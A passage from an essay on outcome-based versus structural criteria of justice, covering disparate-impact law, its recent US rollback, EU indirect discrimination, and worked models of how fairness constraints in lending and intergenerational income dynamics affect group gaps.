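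A pattern of who has what could answer Young's criticism only if it covered more than income. Equal incomes in Ohio would not be enough, since the company could still close the plant next week. The pattern would also have to include power, security and respect, and it would have to last. If a society achieved all that, it is hard to see what Young would have left to criticise. But the pattern would succeed because it already contained everything she cares about, and according to Hertweck and colleagues, no real system fulfils even a simple pattern perfectly.

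### Does history matter in itself?

Nozick would still object to a perfect pattern if people had reached it by theft. He seems to be right in small cases. Two neighbours own equally good bicycles, and one night each steals the other's. Both are as well off as before and their prospects are just as good, yet each has a claim to get their own bicycle back.

The question is harder for groups. Imagine two towns with the same laws, schools and future, where half the people belong to a group that owns a fifth of the land. In one town, the group's members sold their farms after a flood ruined them a century ago. In the other, armed neighbours drove them off their land. If history matters only through its present effects, the towns are equally just. They are also alike under Young's definition of structural injustice, which concerns the threat of domination or deprivation that people face now. Under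 Nozick's theory, only the second town has a wrong to put right.

Many people will feel that the second group has a claim that the first lacks, but it is difficult to say what the claim is. The obvious answer is that its members would be richer if the expulsion had never happened, but *Rectification and Historic Injustice* reports that this simple argument is a non-starter for libertarians and that others share the objection. One familiar difficulty is that, without the expulsion, the group's ancestors would have led different lives and had different children, so most of its present members would never have existed. A more promising answer is that the original owners had a right to compensation, nobody paid it, and their heirs inherited that right. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach likewise define historical injustice in terms of severe wrongs for which neither the victims nor their descendants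 received restitution.

History probably matters in itself when someone has an unmet claim, but most of the case against outcome-based criteria does not depend on this. A photograph of a ball in the air shows its position but not its speed, though both are facts about the present. Similarly, two groups can have the same hiring rate while one lives where schools are improving and the other where employers are leaving. Even someone who thinks the past has no moral importance in itself has reason to study it as evidence of which processes are at work now.

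Young's claim that people who overcame more obstacles are not the equals of those who faced fewer is an exception. Where the obstacles have left no lasting effect, the claim holds only if the past matters in itself, even when nobody is still owed anything.

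## What can be said for outcome criteria?

Most of the objections so far are that equal outcomes can conceal unequal conditions. Someone could accept them all and still think that unequal outcomes, if they persist for years, are good evidence that opportunities were unequal. The political theorist Anne Phillips has made the best-known argument for this view.

### Why expect groups to do equally well?

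Phillips (2004), in *Defending equality of outcome*, argues from equal opportunity to equal results. As Stanford University's *Equality of Outcome* summarises it, anyone who takes equality of opportunity seriously in matters of race, gender and political representation should expect equal outcomes and care about them. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Women and men, taken as large groups, have about the same range of abilities and ambitions.
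2. In a large group, differences in individual talent, effort and luck average out.
3. So if both groups had the same opportunities, they would do about equally well.
4. If one group does worse year after year, its opportunities were probably worse.

The argument depends almost entirely on its first step, which Radcliffe Richards refuses to presume. Phillips (2000), in *Equality, pluralism, universality*, is sympathetic to what Michael Walzer calls a "democratic wager", that talents are spread roughly evenly through the population. On that assumption, if privileges are concentrated among certain people, the cause must be unfair social structures. It is a wager because nobody has proved that average talent is the same across groups. But the averages need only be close enough that the difference between them could not produce a large gap in outcomes.

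Differences in ambition are harder to set aside, although, as Young argued, they may reflect the options people have. Phillips adds that one person's advantages often depend on another's disadvantages. A couple with two high salaries may rely on a nanny's low wages. A man may be able to hold a demanding job because his wife has no paid work and looks after the children, in which case his ambition and her lack of it partly result from the same arrangement.

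How far should a gap shift the burden of proof? Suppose an auditor starts out thinking it equally likely that opportunities in a profession are equal or unequal. The auditor also thinks a lasting gap would appear 90% of the time if they were unequal and 30% of the time if they were equal, because preferences sometimes differ anyway. Bayes' rule then gives the last column. (All the inputs are invented.)

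| What the auditor finds | Chance of this if opportunities are unequal | Chance of this if they are equal | Resulting probability that they are unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting gap | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Parity that nobody aimed at | 10% | 70% | 12.5% |
| Parity imposed by a quota | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Radcliffe Richards could accept the arithmetic but reject the assumption that equal opportunities would produce such a gap 30% of the time. If the figure were 70%, finding a gap would raise the probability that opportunities are unequal only to 56%. A gap is therefore a reason to investigate, and how strong a reason depends on what else we know about the profession.

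If a gap in outcomes between groups is evidence against equal opportunity, then parity that arises on its own must be some evidence for it. Imposed parity is not evidence either way, because it would appear whatever the opportunities were. Even unforced parity is evidence only about opportunities for that particular result. Phillips's argument supports inferring equal outcomes from equal opportunities, but it does not prove that equal outcomes came from equal opportunities.

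Some familiar objections to equal outcomes are weaker when the comparison is between groups rather than individuals. In an example from Stanford University, a charter school has ten applicants for every place, so the children cannot all have the same outcome. Each group can still have the same admission rate, and a lottery would tend to produce this.

Chambers (2006), in *Each Outcome is Another Opportunity*, gives even someone who cares only about opportunity a reason to watch outcomes. In the paper's example, Jeremy and Jason have similar talents, families and schooling at eighteen, but Oxford has room for only one of them and takes Jeremy. They work equally hard and get the same class of degree, but employers prefer the Oxford graduate, and Jeremy's first job brings better clients and better training. Five years later he really is the stronger candidate, and by retirement he is far ahead.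 Chambers argues that it is inconsistent for a theory to secure equal opportunity at only one moment, but unworkable for it to keep doing so indefinitely. A contributor to a Boston Review forum (2023) likewise holds that genuinely equal opportunity requires a great deal of equality of outcome.

Chambers's example concerns two individuals, though. If luck alone separates the Jeremys from the Jasons, each group will have about the same proportion of each, and the groups' averages will match. A gap between groups requires an initial difference, which the same process can then enlarge.

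### Finding structures by comparing groups

Young is the leading critic of judging justice by distributions, but she also defended measuring distributions by group. In *Equality of Whom?* (2001), she opposes the view that inequality is best assessed between individuals. Grouping people by social position can show how that position limits their options, which a ranking of individuals does not show.

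Comparing outcomes between groups can show where to investigate. *Inequality in political philosophy and in epidemiology* quotes a European report which found that, at age 25, Estonian men with higher education could expect to live 17.8 years longer than those who had not finished secondary school. In Malta, Norway, Sweden and Italy, the gap was 3.2 to 5.2 years. Men who leave school early may be a more unusual group in one country than in another, so the figures are not perfectly comparable. But biology is unlikely to explain a gap more than three times as large in Estonia as in Italy, so an official would have good reason to look into Estonian working conditions, drinking and health care.

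Young treats the comparison of outcomes as only a first step. The Shanker Institute's *Mind The Gap* likewise treats a lasting difference between ethnic groups' average test scores as a sign of a problem, and calls identifying that problem a harder question. Young thinks the people concerned have to supply part of the answer. For example, patients who miss appointments know that the last bus leaves at five, which a table of attendance rates does not include.

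*Inequality in political philosophy and in epidemiology* argues that gaps between groups have no moral weight of their own. Both sides of the dispute agree that groups matter only through their effects on individuals, and two groups can have equal averages while some members of each are destitute. But the essay still recommends measuring group gaps, partly because they tend to accompany extreme inequalities between individuals. This seems the right way to defend outcome criteria, which can be worth keeping even if they don't define justice.

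*Equality*, an essay in the journal *Political Concepts*, warns that demands to close gaps make structural inequality visible but often only offset it. Fredman similarly warns that affirmative action can change who holds positions in a structure without changing the structure itself.

### How disparate impact works

American courts have used unequal outcomes to open an inquiry for more than fifty years. The doctrine of disparate impact began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case about diplomas that Bohren and colleagues use to illustrate systemic discrimination. Until 1965, Duke Power employed Black workers at its North Carolina power station only in the labour department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any other department. When federal law forbade this, the company opened the other departments to workers with a high school diploma and added two aptitude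 tests for new employees.

The lower courts found no intention to discriminate in these requirements, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company. It cited 1960 census figures showing that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. It explained the difference by writing that the Black workers had "long received inferior education in segregated schools". Meanwhile, white employees without diplomas had continued to do the same jobs well.

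The Court started from a gap, asked what caused it, and then asked whether the employer had a good enough reason for the rule. It could stop the company from passing on the effects of schools that the Court itself could not repair.

Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* notes that courts later recognised similar claims in housing and credit, and that Congress amended Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. A Title VII case now has up to three stages:

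1. The worker shows that a particular practice, such as a test, causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same purpose with less disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

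For the first stage, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose 120 men and 80 women apply to a firm, which hires 60 of the men and 28 of the women. The rates are 50% and 35%, and

0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70,

which is below 0.80. The firm would have needed to hire 32 women to reach the line. A gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, so chance is a possible but not a likely explanation.

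The ratio of selection rates is a crude measure. In small samples, a single hire can change it sharply. If ten men and ten women apply and the firm hires five men and three women, the ratio is 60%, and hiring one more woman would raise it to the 80% threshold. When selection rates are high, the ratio can miss large differences in rejection rates. An employer who accepts 95% of men and 80% of women passes with a ratio of 84%, although it rejects women four times as often. The agencies' guidelines allow for both problems by calling for caution with small samples and permitting a finding of adverse impact above 80% when the difference is significant.

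The Court also refused to accept parity as a defence. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion in the state government, a ratio of 68%. The state then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones, and argued that this "bottom line" was a sufficient defence. The Court disagreed by five votes to four, holding that the law protects each worker and that promoting other Black candidates did not help one who had failed an unjustified test. American employment law thus treats a gap in outcomes as a reason to question an employer's practices, but does not treat parity as proof that they are lawful.

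In *Status Inequality and Social Groups*, Young (2011) gives a theoretical reason for looking beyond equal treatment. She largely agrees with the legal scholar Owen Fiss that treating people alike when their social advantages differ greatly fails to remedy some harms of inequality and can reinforce them. Duke Power's requirement that everyone have the same diploma is an example of such treatment.

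### The American retreat

On 23 April 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), maintains that equal treatment under the law guarantees equal opportunity, not equal outcomes. It told all agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and the Attorney General to repeal or amend the relevant regulations under Title VI, which forbids racial discrimination in federally funded programmes.

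The Justice Department removed the disparate impact standard from its Title VI regulations in December 2025. In June 2026 the Transportation Department announced it was rescinding part of its rules, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July and will no longer count a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discrimination unless the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar final rule for health programmes.

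Business regulators have moved the same way. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact claims on 7 August 2026, Berry reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rolled back its fair lending rule and then, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*, withdrew advice to lenders on special credit programmes for underserved communities. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines. These appear to be the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

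None of this repeals Title VII, so workers can still sue their employers, and many states have similar laws. The change has a greater effect under Title VI, because the Supreme Court decided in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce its disparate-impact regulations. That left enforcement to the agencies that are now abandoning them. If Title VI covered only intentional discrimination, it would be of little use against a hospital score like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

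The government mainly argues that disparate impact doctrine pushes people to discriminate. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) objects to policies that rebalance outcomes by race. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the Federal Trade Commission argued that discrimination claims that don't require intent exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race. In *Trump Admin Strikes Against DEI on 'Disparate Impact'*, an article in the conservative *Daily Signal*, O'Neil (2026) welcomed the Justice Department's part in the change as a correction of the law.

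In *Trump's Executive Order*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights argues that the order misunderstands the law. It also objects that the order pushes agencies to drop pending cases and to ask courts to lift consent decrees and injunctions won in earlier cases.

The worry about racial balancing has some basis. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones and it feared a lawsuit. But the firefighters who lost their promotions sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them, so the law already forbade what the city had done. The order also describes the presumption of discrimination as nearly insurmountable, which is hard to reconcile with the business-necessity defence. A better complaint is that proving a test predicts performance takes data and experts, and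 a small firm may find it cheaper to hire four more women and avoid having to prove it.

Both sides say they are defending equality of opportunity. They disagree about Phillips's fourth step and about whether anyone should have to explain a lasting gap.

### Indirect discrimination in Europe

The corresponding wrong in European Union law is indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, it occurs when an apparently neutral rule would put people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue it. Because of the words "would put", a claimant can challenge a rule that is likely to do harm before enough people have suffered from it to provide statistical evidence. The directive has no equivalent of the four-fifths threshold, and it applies to housing, schooling and services as well as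 jobs.

An older case about sex and pay shows how far such an inquiry can go. The German department store Bilka denied part-time staff a company pension unless they had worked full time for at least fifteen years, and most part-timers were women. In 1986 the European Court of Justice held this unlawful unless the store showed a real need for the rule. It added that the store did not have to design its pensions around the difficulties of workers with family responsibilities. Under the outcome test, the store had to justify its pension rule, but the Court left alone the division of childcare that had put so many women in part-time work.

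Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, ask which fairness metrics suit such a law. They read EU law as aiming at substantive equality, in a sense close to Fredman's, and divide metrics by how they treat existing inequality. A lender with a perfect predictor, where *D* = *Y* for every applicant, illustrates the division. As the lending example showed, this lender satisfies equal true positive rates and equal precision but not demographic parity. The first two criteria are therefore "bias preserving", because a lender can satisfy them while reproducing the gap in full. Demographic parity is "bias transforming", because the lender would have to either change the decisions or defend the difference.

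Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming metrics for decisions about people. They say that whoever chooses another kind of metric may have to justify the disparity it leaves in place, though they do not say such metrics are illegal. Disparate impact law in America works similarly, in that whoever made a rule must explain the gap it produces.

The names are too strong, however. Equal error rates preserve any difference in base rates, including one with an innocent cause, so calling the difference "bias" assumes that it is unfair before anyone has investigated its cause. Demographic parity does not transform the conditions behind the base rates either. In the lending example, it gave the second group twenty more loans, all to people who then defaulted.

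### Cheap, public and hard to evade

Outcome criteria are practical because they require only counts of applicants and hires, which a journalist or a trade union can check without a causal diagram or a theory of race. An employer can hide a motive and can usually find a neutral reason for any single refusal, but it is much harder to explain away several hundred refusals that fall mostly on one group. The court in the Duke Power case would never have reached a decision if it had first needed a full account of how segregated schools affected each worker.

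A firm can still evade an outcome criterion by reducing the number of applicants used to calculate its hiring rate. The firm that hired 28 of 80 women could discourage applications from 24 of the women it would have rejected anyway, perhaps by advertising where fewer of them would look. It would then hire 28 of 56, or 50%, the same rate as for men, without hiring any more women.

A more serious risk is that an institution meets its target in good faith but does not achieve the target's purpose. After the Supreme Court outlawed segregation in public schools in 1954, a count of legally segregated schools would have fallen to zero. But *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles* (Keswani and Celis, 2024) notes that white families in the South set up private schools with mostly white pupils, and housing discrimination kept many public schools divided in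 practice. Where schools did merge, districts dismissed many well-qualified Black teachers and head teachers, some of whom had founded schools for Black children.

Keswani and Celis fear that fairness constraints on predictive policing can have a similar effect by making the practice look legitimate while the conditions that shape it stay the same. A regulator can reduce this risk by checking outcomes for which the institution has no target. If a firm has a target for hiring women, the pay and promotions of those women five years later will be more informative than the hiring rate, at least until the firm sets targets for those too.

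## What does one round of imposed parity do?

A lender that equalises its approval rates this year also changes who will qualify next year, because repaying a loan improves a borrower's credit record and defaulting damages it. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) worked out how one round of lending changes each group's average credit score. They proved that equal selection rates and equal true positive rates can each raise a disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Either criterion can leave the group worse off than a lender that only maximises profit would. These results contradicted a common expectation that fairness criteria would benefit disadvantaged groups in the long run.

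### How the model works

Each applicant has a credit score, and one group's scores tend to be lower. The lender uses the scores to set a cutoff for each group. Borrowers' scores then rise if they repay and fall if they default, while refused applicants' scores stay the same. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) later drew this sequence as a causal diagram.

For each score *x*, let *π*(*x*) be the share of a group with that score, *τ*(*x*) the share of those people who get a loan, and *ρ*(*x*) the chance that one of them would repay. The basic model assumes that *ρ*(*x*) is the same in both groups, so the score contains everything relevant to repayment. In the paper's simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and a borrower who defaults loses 150. A borrower with score *x* can therefore expect a change of

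Δ(*x*) = 75 × *ρ*(*x*) − 150 × (1 − *ρ*(*x*)),

and the group's mean score changes by

Δ*μ* = Σ *π*(*x*) × *τ*(*x*) × Δ(*x*),

where Σ means adding up the results for every score.

Setting Δ(*x*) to zero gives *ρ*(*x*) = 150/225, or two thirds. On average, borrowers gain from a loan if their chance of repaying is above two thirds and lose if it is below.

The lender has a different break-even point. If a default costs it *k* times what it earns on a repaid loan, its expected profit is proportional to

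*ρ*(*x*) − *k* × (1 − *ρ*(*x*)),

which is zero when *ρ*(*x*) = *k*/(*k* + 1). For a loss four times the profit, that is four fifths. For a loss ten times the profit, it is ten elevenths, or about 91%. The loss is larger because a bank can lose the whole amount it lent but earns only the interest.

Someone with a 75% chance of repaying would therefore gain about 19 points on average from a loan that either lender would refuse. Liu and colleagues assume that lenders are stricter than borrowers' interests require. Under this assumption, a lender free to maximise profit can't lower any group's mean score, because it lends only to people whose scores it expects to rise. The assumption fails for a lender that loses no more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan, perhaps because it charges very high interest. That lender would break even at a repayment probability of one half or less, so it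 would profit from lending to people whose scores it expected to fall.

### The lending example after one round

In the earlier lending example, 60 of 100 applicants in the first group would repay and 30 of 100 in the second, and the lender can rank them perfectly. If it makes 50 loans in each group, all 50 borrowers in the first group repay, and the group's mean rises by 50 × 75 / 100 = 37.5 points. In the second group, 30 borrowers repay and 20 default, so the mean changes by

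(30 × 75 − 20 × 150) / 100 = −7.5.

The table compares this with three other lending rules. It assumes that the first group starts with the higher mean.

| Lending rule | Loans in the first and second groups | Change in first group's mean | Change in second group's mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity at 50% | 50 and 50 | +37.5 | −7.5 | widens by 45 |
| Loans to everyone who would repay | 60 and 30 | +45 | +22.5 | widens by 22.5 |
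| Parity at 30% | 30 and 30 | +22.5 | +22.5 | unchanged |
| Parity at 60% | 60 and 60 | +45 | −22.5 | widens by 67.5 |

The gap widens both when the lender makes 50 loans in each group and when it lends to everyone who would repay. Making 50 loans in each group widens it more, and only that policy lowers the second group's mean.

Parity at 30% avoids this, at the expense of 30 good borrowers in the first group who go without a loan. Demographic parity requires equal rates but leaves the lender to choose the rate, and Liu and colleagues assume it will choose the most profitable one. In this example, each percentage point between 30% and 60% adds good borrowers from the first group and defaulters from the second. If the second group makes up a share *g* of all applicants, and a default costs four times the profit on a repaid loan, a higher rate pays when

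(1 − *g*) × 1 > *g* × 4,

which means when *g* is below one fifth. With groups of equal size, the lender would stop at 30%, and nobody's score would fall. If the second group were a tenth of the applicants, the lender would go up to 60%, because the profit from the larger group would more than cover the defaults. Parity is therefore more dangerous for a small minority. A lender that loses ten times its profit on a default would go up to 60% only if the second group made up less than one eleventh of the applicants.

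### The outcome curve

Real lenders can't rank applicants perfectly, and most applicants could either repay or default. Suppose a disadvantaged group of 100 people includes 20 with a 90% chance of repaying, 20 with a 70% chance and 60 with a 40% chance. A loan changes their scores by an average of +52.5, +7.5 and −60 points, respectively. The lender approves the safest applicants first and loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so without a parity requirement it lends only to the 20 safest.

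| Share of the group who get loans | Change in the group's mean score | Region of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 | the lender's own choice |
| 40% | +12 | relative improvement (the peak) |
| 42.5% | +10.5 | level with the lender's own choice |
| 50% | +6 | relative harm |
| 60% | 0 | stagnation |
| 70% | −6 | active harm |

Liu and colleagues call the graph of these changes an outcome curve. "Relative improvement" means the group does better than under the lender's own choice, and "relative harm" means it does worse. "Active harm" means the mean score falls. The curve rises and then falls because each additional loan goes to someone no more likely to repay than the borrower before.

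A fairness criterion changes the group's selection rate, so its effect depends on how far along the curve it moves the group. Raising this group's rate from 20% to 40% would help the group, but raising it to 70% would harm it. A lender that loses ten times its profit on a default would refuse even people with a 90% chance of repaying. If it therefore made this group no loans, raising the rate to anything below 60% would be an improvement.

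### What the theorems say

Liu and colleagues prove that both criteria can produce relative improvement but can also cause relative or active harm by leading the lender to approve too many applicants. The result depends on the groups' relative sizes, their score distributions, and how the lender's losses compare with the borrowers'.

If a lender would have approved a larger share of the advantaged group, demographic parity never leads it to approve a smaller share of the disadvantaged group than it would have chosen. Requiring equal true positive rates can lower that share. Suppose the disadvantaged group is very unequal, with 20 people who have a 95% chance of repaying and 80 who have a 5% chance, so that 23 would repay on average. The advantaged group has 40 people with a 90% chance and 60 with a 50% chance, so 66 would repay on average.

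A lender that breaks even at 80% makes 20 loans in the disadvantaged group and 40 in the advantaged group. Good borrowers in the disadvantaged group are already more likely to get a loan, with a true positive rate of 83% (19 of 23) compared with 55% (36 of 66) in the advantaged group. To equalise the rates, the lender can either approve more risky applicants in the advantaged group or turn away safe ones in the disadvantaged group. The second option is much cheaper, so the disadvantaged group's loans fall from 20 to about 13, even though the lost loans would have raised borrowers' scores by an average of 64 points each.

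Equal true positive rates are safer in other cases. If one group's scores have the same spread as the other's but are all lower by a fixed amount, parity can, under some further conditions, lower the disadvantaged group's mean score while equal true positive rates raise it. Liu and colleagues also found cases where parity helps and equal true positive rates do harm, so neither criterion is better in general. Penalising a lender for unequal rates, rather than forbidding them, produces results in between.

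### A simulation with real credit scores

To see which of these cases is realistic, Liu and colleagues used the 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 that Hardt and colleagues had studied. The data come from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), which linked credit records to the Social Security Administration's demographic information. The simulation compared Black and white borrowers, with the Black share of the population set at 18%. It counted someone as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months.

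When a default cost the lender four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the mean score of Black borrowers. Equal true positive rates changed their mean by about as much as profit maximisation did, and neither lowered it. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the policies lowered the mean. Parity was safer with a more cautious lender, because that lender chose a lower approval rate for both groups. The 60/30 example shows the same pattern, since 18% lies between one eleventh and one fifth, though with real scores the risks change more gradually.

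The scores and repayment records are real, but the lending and the changes in scores are simulated, including the 150-point loss. The result also depends on whether a default costs four or ten times the profit from a repaid loan, so a regulator can't use it to predict what parity would do at a particular bank.

Jorgensen, Richert and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Fair*, varied some of these assumptions. They generated 100,000 applicants from the same credit data, trained several common types of model to predict repayment, and applied five fairness constraints. Demographic parity had the worst effect on Black applicants' scores, and it still did when a repayment added 100 points on average and a default took away 100, and when those amounts were 150 and 75.

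With the original values of 75 and 150, however, equalizing true positive rates also lowered Black applicants' mean score, which it had not done in the earlier simulation. This is probably because Jorgensen and colleagues trained their models for accuracy. Accuracy gives the same weight to refusing a good borrower as to approving a bad one, so these models lend more freely than a bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. When Black applicants were in the majority, the constraints' effects became more similar, which fits the theorem about small groups.

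### Which assumptions matter?

Liu and colleagues model only one round, arguing that institutions usually re-evaluate a system after some time and that the wider economy may matter more than lending decisions over longer periods. But a fall in the first round need not continue. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulated many rounds and found that parity harmed the advantaged group at first but eventually left both groups better off. *FairSense* (2025), however, describes how repeated defaults could steadily lower a disadvantaged group's scores.

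The mean score is also a rough measure of welfare. With 50 loans in each group, the second group's mean falls by 7.5 points because 30 people gain 75 points, 20 lose 150 and 50 stay the same. Averaging treats two people's gains as offsetting one person's default. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off would judge the result more harshly, while someone who thinks a year with a car was worth a damaged credit record might judge it less harshly. Liu and colleagues note that many of their results hold for other measures of well-being, but a lender would then need to know how much repayment and default affect well-being.

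In the basic model, refused applicants lose no points, so the harm of turning away good borrowers appears only as a wider gap between the groups. The paper includes a way to add a loss for refusal. If refused applicants lost 30 points on average, a loan would be better than a refusal for anyone whose chance of repaying was above 120/225, or 53%, instead of 67%. More lending would then be beneficial, but it still wouldn't help the 20 people in the 60/30 example who were certain to default, unless each of them would lose more than 150 points if refused.

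Every borrower in the model gets the same kind of loan. Real lenders charge people with low scores higher interest, and the Federal Reserve found that Black borrowers appeared to pay somewhat more interest on car and instalment loans than white borrowers with similar scores. Two groups can therefore have equal approval rates while one gets more expensive loans. Higher interest also makes each repaid loan more profitable, which encourages a lender to approve riskier applicants, and the larger payments may cause some of them to default. A bank could instead offer riskier applicants smaller loans that they would be more likely to repay, an option the model leaves out.

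The model also takes each applicant's chance of repaying as given, as the fairness criteria do. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit, census and tax records for over 25 million people to find out where differences in repayment come from. Income and wealth accounted for at most 10% to 35% of the gaps between groups. By comparing children who moved at different ages, the researchers estimated that where people grew up caused at least half of the difference in repayment between hometowns, an effect that one round of loans to adults does not address.

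### When the lender underestimates a group

So far the lender has known each applicant's chance of repaying. Liu and colleagues also consider a lender whose records make a disadvantaged group look riskier than it is. They prove that this lender approves too few of the group's members when it maximises profit or satisfies demographic parity, and, under an extra condition, when it equalises true positive rates. Because the lender's profit-maximising approval rate is too low, a criterion that raises the rate can raise it further before it stops helping the group and starts to do harm.

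Suppose that 45 people in the second group would actually repay, but the lender recognises only 30 of them. Left to itself, it makes 30 loans, and the group's mean rises by 22.5 points. If parity requires 50 loans, and the 15 overlooked borrowers come next in the lender's ranking, 45 borrowers repay and 5 default. The mean changes by

(45 × 75 − 5 × 150) / 100 = +26.25.

The same 50 loans that lowered the mean by 7.5 points now raise it by more than the lender's own choice would. But this happens only if the lender ranks the overlooked borrowers above the bad risks. If it chose the 20 extra borrowers at random from the remaining 70 applicants, only about 4 would repay, and the mean would rise by about 2 points.

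The evidence mostly suggests that, at a given credit score, lenders would tend to overestimate Black Americans' chances of repaying rather than underestimate them. Bakker and colleagues found that among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of white people fell seriously behind on a payment in the next four years. The Federal Reserve had found a difference in the same direction in the 2003 data.

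Yet Black borrowers who always pay on time do get lower scores. Horwich (2026) reports in *Why do some people pay loans on time?* that Black 25-year-olds with spotless records both before and after the score was calculated scored on average more than 30 points lower than white 25-year-olds with equally good records. As in the dispute over COMPAS, both findings can be true because the groups' overall rates differ, in this case their rates of repayment. The theorem about underestimation concerns the chance of repaying at a given score, so the first finding is the relevant one.

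There are two reasons to be cautious about this argument. First, unpaid phone and utility bills were the most common cause of serious delinquency by age 30, and someone who misses a phone bill might still keep up with a mortgage. Second, Bakker and colleagues cite a study of mortgage applicants that found no such difference in accuracy between groups. The argument fits recent immigrants better. The Federal Reserve found that they repaid more reliably than their scores predicted, apparently because their short credit histories resembled those of young people, who repay less reliably.

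### Aiming at improvement directly

Liu and colleagues suggest an alternative to both criteria. The lender chooses the policy that most raises the disadvantaged group's mean score while giving up no more than a fixed amount of profit. The best policy is again a cutoff. The lender approves applicants from the safest down until it reaches either the peak of the outcome curve or the limit on lost profit.

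In the outcome curve example, this would mean 40 loans instead of 20, because people with a 70% chance of repaying gain from a loan on average. The mean rises by 12 points instead of 10.5, a small gain that costs the lender all of its profit from the group. If the lender gave up half as much, it could make 10 extra loans and raise the mean by 11.25 points.

This policy cannot harm the group on average if the lender's predictions are right, and neither criterion guarantees that. It is still outcome-based, but it concerns downstream outcomes instead of decisions or errors. It ignores the other group, so it may not reduce inequality. In the 60/30 example, it would recommend 30 loans for the second group, and the gap would still widen by 22.5 points if the lender made 60 loans in the first.

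The alternative relies heavily on the estimate of how a loan affects a borrower. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 300 points instead of 150, borrowers would need an 80% chance of repaying to break even, and the extra loans to people with a 70% chance would do harm. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such regulation would depend on an accurate model of outcomes.

They also note that separate cutoffs for each group may face legal challenges. In the outcome curve example, the lender would approve people in the disadvantaged group with a 70% chance of repaying, but would require at least 80% from everyone else. An applicant from the other group with the same 70% chance would be turned down, even though they would gain just as much from a loan.

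## Can a closed gap open again?

A gap between groups can reopen after someone closes it if its cause persists. If the gap remains only because of a past disadvantage, it can also fade without intervention. Both outcomes can occur in a simple model economists use to study how income passes from parents to children.

### Income across generations

The model works with ranks. Someone at rank 50 has a higher income than half of the people in the same generation. For each group,

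child's rank = *a* + *b* × parent's rank.

The slope *b* is the share of a difference between parents that carries over to their children. If *b* is 0.3, children whose parents are ten ranks apart will be three ranks apart on average. The constant *a* covers everything else that affects the group's children, such as schools, neighbours and employers.

Suppose a policy brings the parents in two groups to the same average rank, 50. The slope is 0.3 in both groups, but the constant is 25 in the first and 37 in the second. (These numbers are invented. They fit together if the first group is a sixth of the population, since the average rank has to be 50.)

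| | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Children | 40 | 52 | 12 |
| Grandchildren | 37 | 52.6 | 15.6 |
| Steady state | 35.7 | 52.9 | 17.1 |

Most of the gap returns within one generation. Each generation's gap is 0.3 times the previous one plus the 12-point difference between the constants, so the gap levels off at 12 / (1 − 0.3), or 17.1 points. Each group's steady state is *a* / (1 − *b*), the rank at which parents and children match on average.

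The parents' ranks do not appear in either formula. If the constants were equal, a gap of 17.1 points would shrink to 5.1 in one generation and 1.5 in the next without any policy. In this model, an old disadvantage disappears quickly unless something keeps renewing it. Equalising incomes once has no lasting effect unless the constants also change.

Estimates from real data are close to these numbers. In *Race and Economic Opportunity in the United States*, Chetty, Hendren and colleagues (2020) linked census and tax records for about 20 million children born between 1978 and 1983. The table gives rounded figures for household income.

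| Children | Constant | Slope | Steady state |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 37 | 0.32 | 54 |
| Hispanic | 36 | 0.26 | 49 |
| Black | 25 | 0.28 | 35 |

Hispanic families' incomes were moving towards those of white families, but the Black–white gap was likely to persist at about 19 points in income rank. If Black and white parents both averaged rank 50, Black children would average about rank 39 and white children about rank 53. Equal parental incomes would therefore remove less than a third of the 19-point gap, and only for one generation.

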